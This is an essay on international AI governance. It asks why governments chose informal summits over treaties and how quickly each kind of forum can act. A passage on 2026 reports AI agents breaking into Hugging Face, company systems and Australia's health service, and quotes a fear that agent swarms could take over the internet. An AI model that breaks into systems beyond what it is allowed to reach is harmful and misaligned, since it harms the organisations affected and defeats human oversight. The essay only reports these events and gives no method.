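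This last result is hard to reconcile with Vabulas and Snidal's finding that informal organizations specialize in security far more often than formal ones do. They suggest that governments like informal forums for security because they need not record votes or leave a paper trail. The two studies covered different organizations, which may explain the disagreement. Roger's sample contains only bodies founded by OECD members, many of them allies that trust each other enough to sign defence treaties. He also classed every organization dealing with security or money as needing secrecy, which is a crude measure.

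When two governments could each gain by cheating, each wants evidence that the other is serious. In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier explains that a government can provide some of this evidence by going through a long treaty negotiation and a difficult ratification, or by accepting obligations that would be damaging to break. An informal forum spares governments these burdens but also deprives them of the evidence. Verdier argues that informal cooperation can therefore last only if a government that is let down can turn to another partner.

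A country that wants to share research on AI safety has several possible partners, but no other country can replace the United States or China in an effort to restrain the development of the most powerful systems.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the functional trade-off works. Suppose a government would gain 100 points a year if every country fully kept a set of promises about AI. Putting the promises in a treaty would deliver 90% of that benefit, but only after the six years it would take to come into force, while a declaration would take six months and deliver 40%.

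Each option is worth the number of years it operates multiplied by the points it delivers each year. If the government looks ten years ahead, the treaty operates for four years and is worth 4 × 90 = 360 points. The declaration operates for nine and a half years and is worth 9.5 × 40 = 380 points. The government narrowly prefers the declaration, even though countries comply with the treaty more than twice as well.

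| Assumptions | Treaty | Declaration | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, ten years | 360 | 380 | Declaration |
| Treaty takes five years instead of six | 450 | 380 | Treaty |
| Declaration delivers 30% instead of 40% | 360 | 285 | Treaty |
| Government looks sixteen years ahead | 900 | 620 | Treaty |
| Sixteen years, but only a 60% chance that the treaty ever comes into force | 540 | 620 | Declaration |
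| Sixteen years, but technical change halves the value of the treaty's rules | 450 | 620 | Declaration |

The choice depends heavily on how far ahead a government looks. With the starting figures for delay and compliance, the two options are worth the same to a government that looks about 10.4 years ahead. A prime minister who faces an election in eighteen months may therefore choose differently from an official who expects to work on AI for twenty years, even if they agree about everything else.

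The last row is the most relevant to AI. Precise rules written for today's systems may fit poorly by the time enough countries have ratified them. Negotiators could write more general rules or make the treaty easy to amend, but the treaty would then lose some of the firmness that made it attractive.

The example leaves out the burden of negotiating and any loss of sovereignty, both of which would count against the treaty. It also assumes that the government must choose between the two. If it made the declaration first and replaced it with the treaty after six years, it would gain 220 points from the declaration and 360 from the treaty over the ten years. The total of 580 is much more than either would give alone. But the declaration may make the treaty less likely, because governments can say that they have already dealt with the problem. In their 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal accept that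 informal organizations can be either building blocks for wider cooperation or stumbling blocks to it.

### Politics at home

The functional explanation treats each country as a single decision-maker, which Roger thinks misses much of what happens. He argues that the form of an organization depends on which part of each government leads the negotiations, what opposition it faces at home, and which country has the most bargaining power.

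He first argues that the choice depends on who is in charge. Elected politicians and the ministries they run tend to prefer treaties. A minister gains more prestige from signing a treaty than a memorandum, and a treaty is harder for the next government to undo. Independent agencies, such as financial regulators, tend to prefer informal bodies because a treaty would bring in legislators, lawyers and diplomats, who might interfere with the agency's work.

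Politicians and agencies may not get the kind of body they prefer. Politicians may turn to an informal one when too many people at home could block a treaty, and agencies may have to accept a more formal one when politicians join the talks. Competition regulators in the United States and Europe, for example, had long cooperated informally. Trade officials became more involved from the 1980s, and they were much more willing than the regulators to put competition policy on the agenda of the World Trade Organization.

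If governments still disagree about what form an institution should take, the strongest is likely to get its way. After the Second World War, governments negotiated a treaty for an International Trade Organization. American interest groups and then Congress opposed it, so American officials instead built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which had no secretariat of its own. European governments may have wanted something more formal, but the American economy was too important for them to go ahead without the United States.

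Ratifying a treaty is especially difficult in the United States because the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes in a full Senate. In 2023 the Democrats and their allies had 51 seats, so President Biden would have needed at least 16 Republicans to approve an AI treaty.

Roger's statistical results support his account fairly well. For an average organization in his sample, an increase of one standard deviation in the role of independent agencies raised the probability that it would be informal by about 20 percentage points. A similar increase in domestic obstacles raised it by about 13 points. The chance to cheat lowered it by about 15 points, so the functional explanation seems incomplete rather than wrong.

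Roger warns that many informal organizations may be poorly matched to the problems they face, because governments chose them to avoid opponents at home or to protect an agency's independence. If he is right, their growth in number, from 31 in 1975 to 179 in 2005 in his data, is weak evidence that they work.

The most serious objection is that Roger may have reversed cause and effect. Governments may let independent agencies take the lead because a problem is technical and offers little chance to cheat, and such problems may not need a treaty anyway. Roger tried to address this by comparing organizations that faced similar obstacles and had similar needs for secrecy and enforcement. He still found that agencies had an effect, but the estimates were less certain, and he could match organizations only on the things he had measured.

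American presidents can also avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by using executive agreements, which make up most of the country's binding international agreements. A president who wanted a modest AI agreement might have used one, although Congress would probably have objected if it required major changes to American law. Roger doubts that his account applies to non-democracies, where rulers face different obstacles and agencies are rarely independent, so it does little to explain China's choices.

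### Shifts in power

Governments may also choose informal forums because they are unsure which countries will be powerful in future. A treaty organization usually fixes its voting rules and its members' duties, which can be very difficult to change later. In their 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal argue that when a leading country is in decline and its successors are not yet clear, no country wants to be locked into a new arrangement. An established power can use an informal forum to coordinate with its friends while it still has influence, and rising countries can use one to bargain together, as the BRICS countries do.

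Vabulas and Snidal doubt that formal rules generally protect weak countries while informal ones favour strong countries. Randall Stone has argued something like this about the way powerful countries influence decisions inside formal organizations. But some formal rules favour strong countries. The World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property suit rich countries, and the United States has a formal veto over constitutional changes at the Inter-American Development Bank. Weaker countries also use informal groups, such as the G77 group of developing countries.

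Strong countries belong to more informal organizations. According to Vabulas and Snidal, the eight members of the old G8 belong to the most, with 47 to 59 each, while most smaller and poorer countries belong to between 10 and 20. European countries turned to informal organizations first, and the United States, China, India and South Korea followed. These figures cover only membership, and Vabulas and Snidal leave how established and rising powers use the organizations to future research.

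The timing does not fit especially well either. The number of informal organizations grew quickly in the 1990s, when the United States was unusually dominant and had little reason to worry about its successors. The explanation is also rather flexible, since almost any informal forum can count as evidence for it if established powers use such forums to keep their position and rising powers use them to improve theirs.

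### Cheaper travel and communication

The first three explanations concern the demand for informal cooperation. Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance* looks at what has made it possible, including easier communication and travel. In 1866 the American secretary of state sent a 780-word telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Woodrow Wilson spent nine days at sea each way when he went to Europe after the First World War, but by the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower could fly there in about nine hours.

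When communication was slow and expensive, governments concentrated diplomacy in a few cities, such as Geneva and New York. They kept permanent missions there, where an organization's staff supplied technical advice and the diplomats sent reports home. Once leaders could meet easily and officials could email their counterparts abroad, governments needed these central offices less. Manulak and Snidal describe a newer arrangement in which leaders make the political decisions at a summit and networks of national experts work out the details.

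The dates fit this explanation quite well. Only 13 of the 149 informal organizations in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset existed before 1970, and six of those were regional, so their members did not have far to travel. Since 1990 the number of informal organizations has risen from 27 to more than 140, while the number of formal ones has barely changed.

Manulak and Snidal also disagree with Roger about what politicians want. They think heads of government often gain from informal forums, which let leaders deal with each other directly and rely less on their foreign ministries. In Roger's account, a leader who faces little opposition at home should prefer the prestige and permanence of a treaty. The AI summits are useful for comparing the two views because leaders' offices were closely involved from the start.

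Technology cannot explain why governments choose a treaty in one case and a summit in another, because the same aircraft and computers are available for both. Manulak and Snidal themselves say that lower start-up costs are only part of the explanation, and that giving a new task to an existing organization is usually easier than creating a new one. Informal meetings can also be expensive. The G8 and G20 summits that Canada hosted in 2010 cost more than twice the OECD's annual budget.

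### Why Britain called a summit

In September 2023, Britain set five objectives for the Bletchley summit. It wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI and to agree on how to continue working together. The other three objectives concerned joint research, the benefits of AI, and what companies should do about safety, and none of the five was to agree a treaty.

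In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He was talking mainly about British law, but the same argument applies to a treaty. He hoped the summit would produce a first international statement on the risks of AI, and proposed a panel of experts to study them.

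The functional explanation fits this well if the problem was to agree on what the risks were. Governments were very uncertain about the technology, and a country gains little by cheating on a shared description of its dangers. The explanation fits much less well if the problem was to restrain companies and countries racing to build more powerful systems. They would have a lot to gain from cheating, so the functional explanation would point to a formal organization with inspectors. Roger's warning about poorly matched organizations seems fair if people expect the summits to provide that restraint.

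The later summits also fit poorly with the functional explanation, which predicts that governments will want more formal arrangements as a forum gains participants and takes on more subjects. Paris had far more participants than Bletchley and a much broader agenda, yet the series did not become more formal. However, two or three years may be too short for such a change.

Roger's account explains Britain's part in the decision less well. The prime minister's office led the preparations through two representatives Sunak chose, and Parliament rarely stops a British government from ratifying a treaty. By Roger's account, an elected leader in that position should have preferred something formal. Sunak did want prestige, and had said in June that he hoped to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation. But he had to face an election by January 2025, and a summit could bring him attention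 long before a treaty could. This is consistent with Manulak and Snidal's view that leaders like informal forums, and with the importance of a short time horizon in the calculation above, but it does not prove that the election affected his choice.

The decision to invite China was controversial, and the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had defended the decision in September, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field. Sunak made a similar argument in his October speech.

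A summit made it easier to include China without accepting it as a permanent partner. China could endorse the Bletchley Declaration without joining the second day's statement on safety testing. A treaty organization would normally have had to give China defined rights, and some of Britain's allies might have refused to join on those terms. This fits the argument about shifting power, since Britain could involve a rising country without settling its future role. It also fits the functional argument about flexibility, and the public statements give no reason to prefer either explanation.

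### What the United States accepted and refused

The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and announced its own AI safety institute at the time of the summit. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, on the same day as Britain and the EU. The Biden administration was therefore willing to sign a formal text on AI, though signing did not oblige the United States to ratify it.

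The treaty deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It largely leaves out national security, and China was not involved. It therefore does not show that governments could have made the same arrangement formally. A functionalist could reasonably say that governments chose different forms because the problems differed.

The Trump administration declined to endorse the Paris statement in February 2025, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

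Concern for sovereignty explains the American position since 2025 better than the difficulty of ratification does. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it did not need ratifying. The Senate's rules were the same under both presidents, but the administration's view of international regulation had changed. The administration would accept an informal text when it found the content acceptable, but it opposed giving an international body authority over AI.

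Ratification may still have influenced the original design. British officials knew that a treaty with serious obligations could fail to win ratification in the United States, and they might have ruled one out without much discussion. If so, their speeches may barely mention the problem. The reasons Sunak gave, however, were uncertainty about the technology and the need to involve the leading AI countries.

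### China's proposal for a formal organization

China has taken a different approach by supporting the creation of an international institution for AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, supported talks at the United Nations on creating one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted the organization to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

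A permanent headquarters would set the organization apart from the AI summits, which are held in a different place each time. But even with a treaty and its own staff, it might place few limits on AI, because a treaty can create a large office and assign it only undemanding work, such as running training courses.

Li said that efforts to govern AI were fragmented and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He wanted China to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. Sharing them takes money and staff every year, so a secretariat would be useful. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that African governments may prefer formal organizations partly because their staff can provide technical help and they offer attractive jobs to people from member countries. A Shanghai organization could appeal to these governments for the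 same reasons.

China would also gain from hosting a formal organization's headquarters, because its influence as host would last as long as the organization, rather than mainly for the year or so that a summit host gets. It could also help write the rules from the beginning instead of waiting for another government to invite it. China was already calling for a formal institution before Bletchley, so its absence from the later summit texts cannot have been its original reason for wanting one.

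The proposal counts against any simple claim that AI by its nature calls for an informal forum, because Britain and China were responding to the same technology and preferred different arrangements. A functionalist can reply that they had different tasks in mind: Britain wanted to discuss risks, and China wanted to spread access to AI. Someone who stresses power can say that each government chose the form that would give it the most influence. Both explanations fit the public record.

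### Which explanations the record supports

The evidence best supports a limited version of the functional explanation. Britain wanted governments that did not all trust each other to discuss a poorly understood technology early, and a summit was a sensible way to do that. Sunak's stated reasons match this, although leaders tend to present their motives favourably. The explanation fit less well as the series grew and people began to expect more from it.

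Cheap travel and communication helped, most visibly when the leaders met by video for the Seoul summit, but they do not explain why Britain chose a summit over a treaty.

The role of domestic politics is harder to judge. The American record since 2025 shows that a change of president can matter more than the rules on ratification, and the British decision does not fit the pattern Roger found among independent agencies. His argument about domestic obstacles could still be right if British officials dropped the idea of a treaty because they expected the US Senate to reject it.

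The record does not show whether that possibility is the right explanation, whether Britain genuinely believed a treaty would have been premature, or whether it wanted to keep China's status open, because all three would have led it to hold the same summit. Internal papers might show whether officials seriously considered a treaty and who argued against it. British government records normally become public after about twenty years, so those on Bletchley should be released around 2043.

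## How fast an informal forum can act

Vabulas and Snidal expect informal forums to be fast and useful in a crisis. Both claims are easier to check than most in this field because the dates of summits and treaties are recorded. Governments have to call a meeting, agree on a text and put it into effect. They can be quick at one stage and slow at the next, and the lack of a treaty helps more with some stages than with others.

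### What the lack of a treaty speeds up

A host needs little more than a date, a venue and a guest list to call an informal meeting. But treaty talks usually require a mandate, which is formal authorization setting out what negotiators may discuss and accept. For example, the European Commission can negotiate a treaty for the EU only after the member states have authorized it.

Leaders can also endorse a declaration on the day they meet, and it needs no further approval. A signed treaty usually has little legal force until enough governments have ratified it, often after a vote in parliament.

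A declaration takes roughly as long to put into effect as a treaty. Governments that promise to test AI systems before release have to find the money, hire the testers and perhaps pass a law in either case. A treaty may even take less time at this stage, since many countries change their laws before they ratify.

An informal forum can usually act faster than states can negotiate a new treaty, but not necessarily faster than an existing formal organization. The UN Security Council met on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, and on 28 September it ordered all 189 UN members to freeze terrorists' assets. No informal forum could have created a legal duty for so many countries in seventeen days. The Council could because states had given it the authority in 1945 and its members keep diplomats in New York year-round.

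### The G20 and the financial crisis

The G20 in 2008 is the standard example of a fast informal forum. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September. On 22 October the White House announced a summit of G20 leaders, which opened 23 days later. The leaders agreed a 47-point plan for reforming financial regulation and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year.

The G20 leaders went further in London on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman Brothers failed. They announced a $1.1 trillion package: $500 billion for the International Monetary Fund to lend, $250 billion in special drawing rights (a reserve asset that the Fund issues to its members), $250 billion to support trade and $100 billion in lending by development banks. They also created the Financial Stability Board.

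Some decisions took much longer to carry out than others. The Fund issued the special drawing rights in August 2009, within five months. The enlarged credit line meant to supply most of its new lending money began operating only in March 2011. In 2010 the leaders endorsed a plan to give emerging economies more votes in the Fund, but it took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

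The G20's response is slightly less impressive because others had acted before its leaders met in Washington. The G7's finance ministers agreed a plan for supporting banks on 10 October 2008. The Fund approved large loans to Ukraine and Hungary in the first week of November, and China announced a stimulus package worth about $586 billion on 9 November. The summit may have helped to keep governments' policies aligned, but governments had already started to act without it. The summit also relied on nine years of meetings between the same countries' finance ministers, so the preparation took longer than 23 days.

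### Bletchley and the Council of Europe's treaty

In the autumn of 2023, governments were working on the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty at the same time.

| Step | Bletchley Declaration | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation begins | June 2023, when Britain announces the summit | September 2019, when a committee starts studying the idea |
| Negotiation | Between June and November 2023 | From spring 2022, in earnest from spring 2023 |
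| Final text | 1 November 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
| Governments endorse or sign | 1 November 2023 | From 5 September 2024 |
| First ratification | Not required | 15 May 2026, by the EU |
| Entry into force | Not applicable | Not yet, as of late October 2026 |

Much of the difference comes from the years before formal negotiations began. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes how the first committee spent more than two years on feasibility studies, consultations and an outline of a possible treaty. Formal negotiations followed in 2022, but European Commission officials deliberately slowed them down. The officials had no mandate until the member states gave them one in November 2022, and they did not want the treaty to contradict the AI Act, which the EU was still writing.

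According to Hoxtell, American negotiators pressed for general principles because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and they had no comprehensive domestic policy to guide them. Once the talks had properly begun, however, the negotiators finished the text in only about a year. Britain took just under five months from announcing its summit to publishing the declaration, which is faster, but not dramatically.

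The longest delay has come since the treaty opened for signature. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force at least three months after the fifth. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Even if the other four ratifications come in December 2026, the treaty cannot enter into force before April 2027, about five years after the negotiations began.

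Ratifying the treaty was relatively easy for the EU because it already had the AI Act, and it declared when it ratified that it would apply the treaty to companies through that law. The European Parliament still had to approve the treaty, and did so by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Other signatories may have to consult ministries, check their existing laws and draft new ones. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, also suggests a more political reason. Some governments may be in no hurry for the treaty to enter into force, because a conference of its parties will then begin to interpret it and monitor how they carry it out. Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law".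 Governments gain a good reputation as soon as they sign, while most of the obligations come later. Signing does legally oblige a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it.

If Jimoh is right, the treaty has so far worked much like a declaration, and it arrived ten months after Bletchley. But comparing their speed makes the summit look better than it should, because the Bletchley Declaration contained nothing for a parliament to enact, so governments could finish with it on the day they endorsed it. The treaty creates legal duties, though Hoxtell expects its exemptions for national security and most private companies to limit its effect. Many of the negotiating governments preferred a text that more countries could accept to a more ambitious one. The extra years have produced a text that is more binding than Bletchley's but not especially demanding.

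### The lengthening gaps between summits

The first AI summit, at Bletchley, was called quickly, but each gap between summits since then has been longer than the one before. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues could still describe a summit every six months as current practice.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI is changing. The last two columns of the table show how much a measure of AI capability would grow between summits if it doubled every seven months or every four months. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

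| Gap between opening days | Days | Months | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 202 | 6.6 | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 265 | 8.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 371 | 12.2 | 3.3 times | 8.3 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 490 | 16.1 | 4.9 times | 16 times |

At the faster rate, AI systems would improve about five times as much before Geneva as they did between Bletchley and Seoul. A declaration drafted for one system may well not cover what a later system can do if the later one scores sixteen times as high on some measure, though it is not necessarily sixteen times as dangerous or useful.

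Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a more specific estimate in an essay that Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* quoted in September 2026. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's fear, and he has a commercial interest in how governments respond. But governments that took it seriously would not want to wait nine months for the Geneva summit.

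Velasco and colleagues warned that annual summits might respond too slowly to very rapid developments. They also thought that a summit every six months could strain hosts without a permanent secretariat, leave little time to carry out earlier promises, and be difficult for poorer countries to attend. They recommended a yearly summit with a smaller technical and ministerial meeting in between. The series has not adopted this schedule.

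The lack of a secretariat may therefore have helped Britain call the first meeting quickly but slowed later hosts, whose summits were larger. It cannot fully explain their slower pace, because the G7 and the G20 also have no secretariat and still meet every year.

### The security incidents of 2026

A series of security incidents in 2026 gave governments a reason to meet early. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Arab News, investigators later found that agents had been probing the platform since May. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. The same month, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had hacked his country's health service in June. *Генеральні директори OpenAI та Anthropic закликали ООН створити колективні механізми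 захисту* (2026), a news report from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, covers both disclosures.

Governments publicly used other channels, and no public report shows any of them trying to reconvene the participants of the AI summits. India had hosted the last summit and Switzerland was preparing the next, so either could plausibly have proposed an emergency meeting. One of them may have asked in private and found little interest.

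Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, to ask him to support a plan for regulating AI. Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to Støre's account in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026). On 21 September Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published a joint call for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems. It had the support of 22 leaders, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

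Two days later the UN Security Council held an emergency meeting on AI, which France had called. The Hong Kong newspaper am730's *AI巨頭赴安理會示警失控風險* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to share good practice instead of building a global system of regulation. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better oversight, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so it was unlikely to order anything.

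The United States preferred to deal directly with China and technology companies. LB.ua reported that Trump and Xi Jinping would discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, and Washington announced such a channel after they met. The White House also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies at the end of September.

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies. The leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway took part, along with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Seven companies signed the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, and promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable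 or penalties.

These events support the claim that informal methods suit a crisis. A text message and a video call were enough to bring leaders together, without anyone having to negotiate a mandate. But the events count against the idea that the AI summit series is the natural place for such a response. They also show that a formal organization can act quickly too, since the Security Council met only two days after Støre and Stubb published their appeal.

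### Whether an annual summit could handle an emergency

Defenders of the series can reply that nobody designed it for emergencies. Velasco and colleagues described it as a forum for dialogue and consensus-building, without the UN's decision-making authority or even the G20's influence over economic policy. By that standard, the series did not fail in 2026. Governments took a security problem to the Security Council and left the summit to its longer-term work. NDTV reports that Switzerland wants Geneva to help establish stable processes for international dialogue, which is a reasonable aim for a meeting planned a year ahead.

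Members of the G7 and the G20 use these forums in emergencies, although they weren't designed for that either. G7 leaders met by video on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine. G20 leaders met by video on 26 March 2020, fifteen days after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic. In both cases a country already held the presidency and knew which governments to invite. To call an emergency meeting of the AI summit series, India or Switzerland would have had to decide which of more than 90 governments to invite.

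American opposition may matter more than whom to invite. On 22 September, the day before the Security Council met, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he might have rejected an emergency AI summit too. Yet Bessent joined Macron's meeting seven weeks later, so the administration was willing to take part in at least some informal talks. Although Macron had hosted the Paris summit in 2025 and knew many of the people involved, he called a new meeting with its own guest list.

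In February 2026, before any of these incidents, Chatham House warned that a crisis might arrive before governments had built effective rules for AI. It recommended preparing for one in smaller groups because it thought the New Delhi summit was too crowded to make much progress. Governments did largely respond in smaller groups that autumn, though they seem to have improvised this rather than planned it.

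The G20, an older forum, may be the next to take up AI. Libnanews reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, intends to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain takes over in December, so its officials will have more than six months to work on AI with the other members before the Geneva summit opens.

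## Confidentiality, vague wording and deniability

Summit declarations are not legally binding, which is part of the reason governments can agree on them quickly. A government that endorses a declaration can later disown, reinterpret or quietly drop it. This deniability helps countries that distrust each other to endorse the same text, but it also makes the text less reliable.

### Three kinds of deniability

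Legal deniability means that a government has no legal obligation to keep its commitments. A minister can promise to test AI systems without asking parliament to ratify anything or giving up sovereignty, and nobody can take the next minister to court for abandoning the promise. Every other government has the same freedom, so none of them gains much assurance that the others will keep their promises.

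Informational deniability means that no vote or public record shows who said what. A minister can propose an idea in a closed meeting, or give up an old position, without having to defend it at home. But voters can't tell what their government argued for, and a few years later the participants may disagree about what they agreed to.

A chair's statement gives participants authorial deniability because the text is the host's, not theirs. The host can include a point that most participants supported without asking the rest to approve it, and a participant who dislikes the result can call it the host's opinion. The statement can therefore go further than a negotiated declaration, but it is weaker evidence that anyone except the host agreed.

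A document can offer one kind of deniability without the others. A declaration with a published list of endorsers gives them legal deniability but makes it hard for them to disown the text. A treaty binds its parties, but if they negotiated it in private, outsiders may never learn who wanted which clause.

Vague wording helps a government reinterpret a text, whether or not the text is binding. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, and governments have argued ever since about whether this meant all of them. Drafters of summit texts often use phrases such as "as appropriate", which let each government decide when a promise applies. More governments can then accept the promise, but it is harder to show that any of them has broken it.

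### Whether informal forums keep secrets better

Vabulas and Snidal think informal forums protect secrets better because they leave few records, while formal organizations have increasingly adopted transparency rules. For example, governments may want to publicize a common standard for nuclear exports but hide the information they exchange to apply it.

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued the opposite in 2018. A government that discovers another country's secret nuclear programme may keep quiet because publishing the evidence would expose its spies or satellites. A strong formal organization can receive the evidence in confidence, check it with its own inspectors and announce a conclusion without revealing the source. The International Atomic Energy Agency did roughly this in 1993, when the United States gave it satellite images of North Korean nuclear sites.

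Vabulas and Snidal reply that many informal bodies deal with nuclear matters, which they take as a sign that governments would rather guard secrets this way than trust a secretariat with them. The number of such bodies is not very strong evidence for this, because governments may have chosen them to protect their autonomy, and the number does not show how often secrets leak.

The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of secrets. Frank talk between leaders is safest if nobody writes it down, but sensitive evidence is useful only if someone stores it securely and can examine it later.

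An informal meeting suits a leader who might admit in private to being afraid of falling behind a rival. Sharing test results that show how an AI model could help someone build a weapon requires secure computers and vetted staff, which the summit series doesn't have. Governments have arranged this kind of cooperation elsewhere, including in an agreement that the British and American testing institutes signed in April 2024, according to HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*.

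### Two texts from Bletchley

Endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration could deny that it bound them legally, but they could hardly deny endorsing it, since Britain published it with their names. Its passage on safety testing puts most of the responsibility on developers. Governments "affirm" that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong duty to make them safe, and "encourage" those companies to be open about their plans.

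The second day produced a more specific text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which is a chair's statement about a session with the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten AI companies. China was not among them. The governments recognized that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders test the most advanced models before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own testing capability, share results with countries where a model would be used, and work towards common standards.

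Nearly all of these points are qualified. Governments would act under their own legal frameworks, invest "depending on their circumstances" and share results where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The UK government's press release that day was much less cautious, announcing that countries and companies "have agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing" (UK government, 2023).

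This is an example of authorial deniability. Britain could announce a plan, while any other participant could point out that it had only attended a session that Britain summarized. But the deniability was limited because the statement named every government and company in the room, so any that strongly disagreed would have had an obvious reason to object.

Even the host can avoid committing itself to a text it publishes as chair. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's roundtables, includes a note that Britain was publishing it as chair and "not as a UK government policy document". The participants had not endorsed the summaries either.

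The two Bletchley texts are weak evidence that a chair's statement allows more ambitious wording than a negotiated declaration, because they differed in guest list as well as authorship. The second-day group was much smaller than the first-day group and consisted mostly of American allies, so Britain might have obtained similar promises from it in a negotiated text.

### The Paris statement

EU records show unusually clearly how the Paris statement was negotiated. Although the text was not binding, the European Commission asked the member states for permission to negotiate it. They gave permission in December 2024, discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and received the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February.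 The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) includes a note in which Italy reserved its decision on joining one of the statement's projects because it had too few details.

Informal forums are supposed to avoid leaving this sort of written record, but the Paris summit left one because a formal organization took part. The record covers only the European side, so it does not show what American, British or Chinese negotiators asked France to change.

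A few days before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published the full draft of 30 January, which several sources had given to the publication. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, dismissed it as platitudes. He thought that signing such a text would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that Britain should strongly consider refusing too if the United States refused. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI complained that the draft contained no action on the risks of AI. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, was kinder and welcomed a planned observatory on AI's energy use.

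France had time to respond to the criticism but changed almost nothing. The final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of endorsers, differs from the leaked draft only in details such as the number of participating countries and a spelled-out abbreviation.

On the first day of the summit, The Times reported that the United States had set conditions for the statement, which was not to mention existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, describes the report. If the Times report was accurate, the final text met only the condition on existential risk, which the leaked draft had already met. Both versions mention UN resolutions and the energy observatory.

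Other reports gave overlapping explanations. According to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, Politico identified the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI, words that both appear in the statement's title, as the obstacle. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also mentions reported American unease about diversity and the emphasis on multilateral cooperation.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. Vance indicated the administration's general view in a speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", but did not explain which words it had rejected. This left the administration free to endorse a later text without explaining why an objection no longer applied.

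A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street said that the statement did not reflect British policy on opportunity and security, and denied following the Americans. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

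These reasons were hard to match to particular sentences in the statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The British position makes more sense as a complaint about what France had left out of the statement, which has one short paragraph on trust and safety and does not mention national security.

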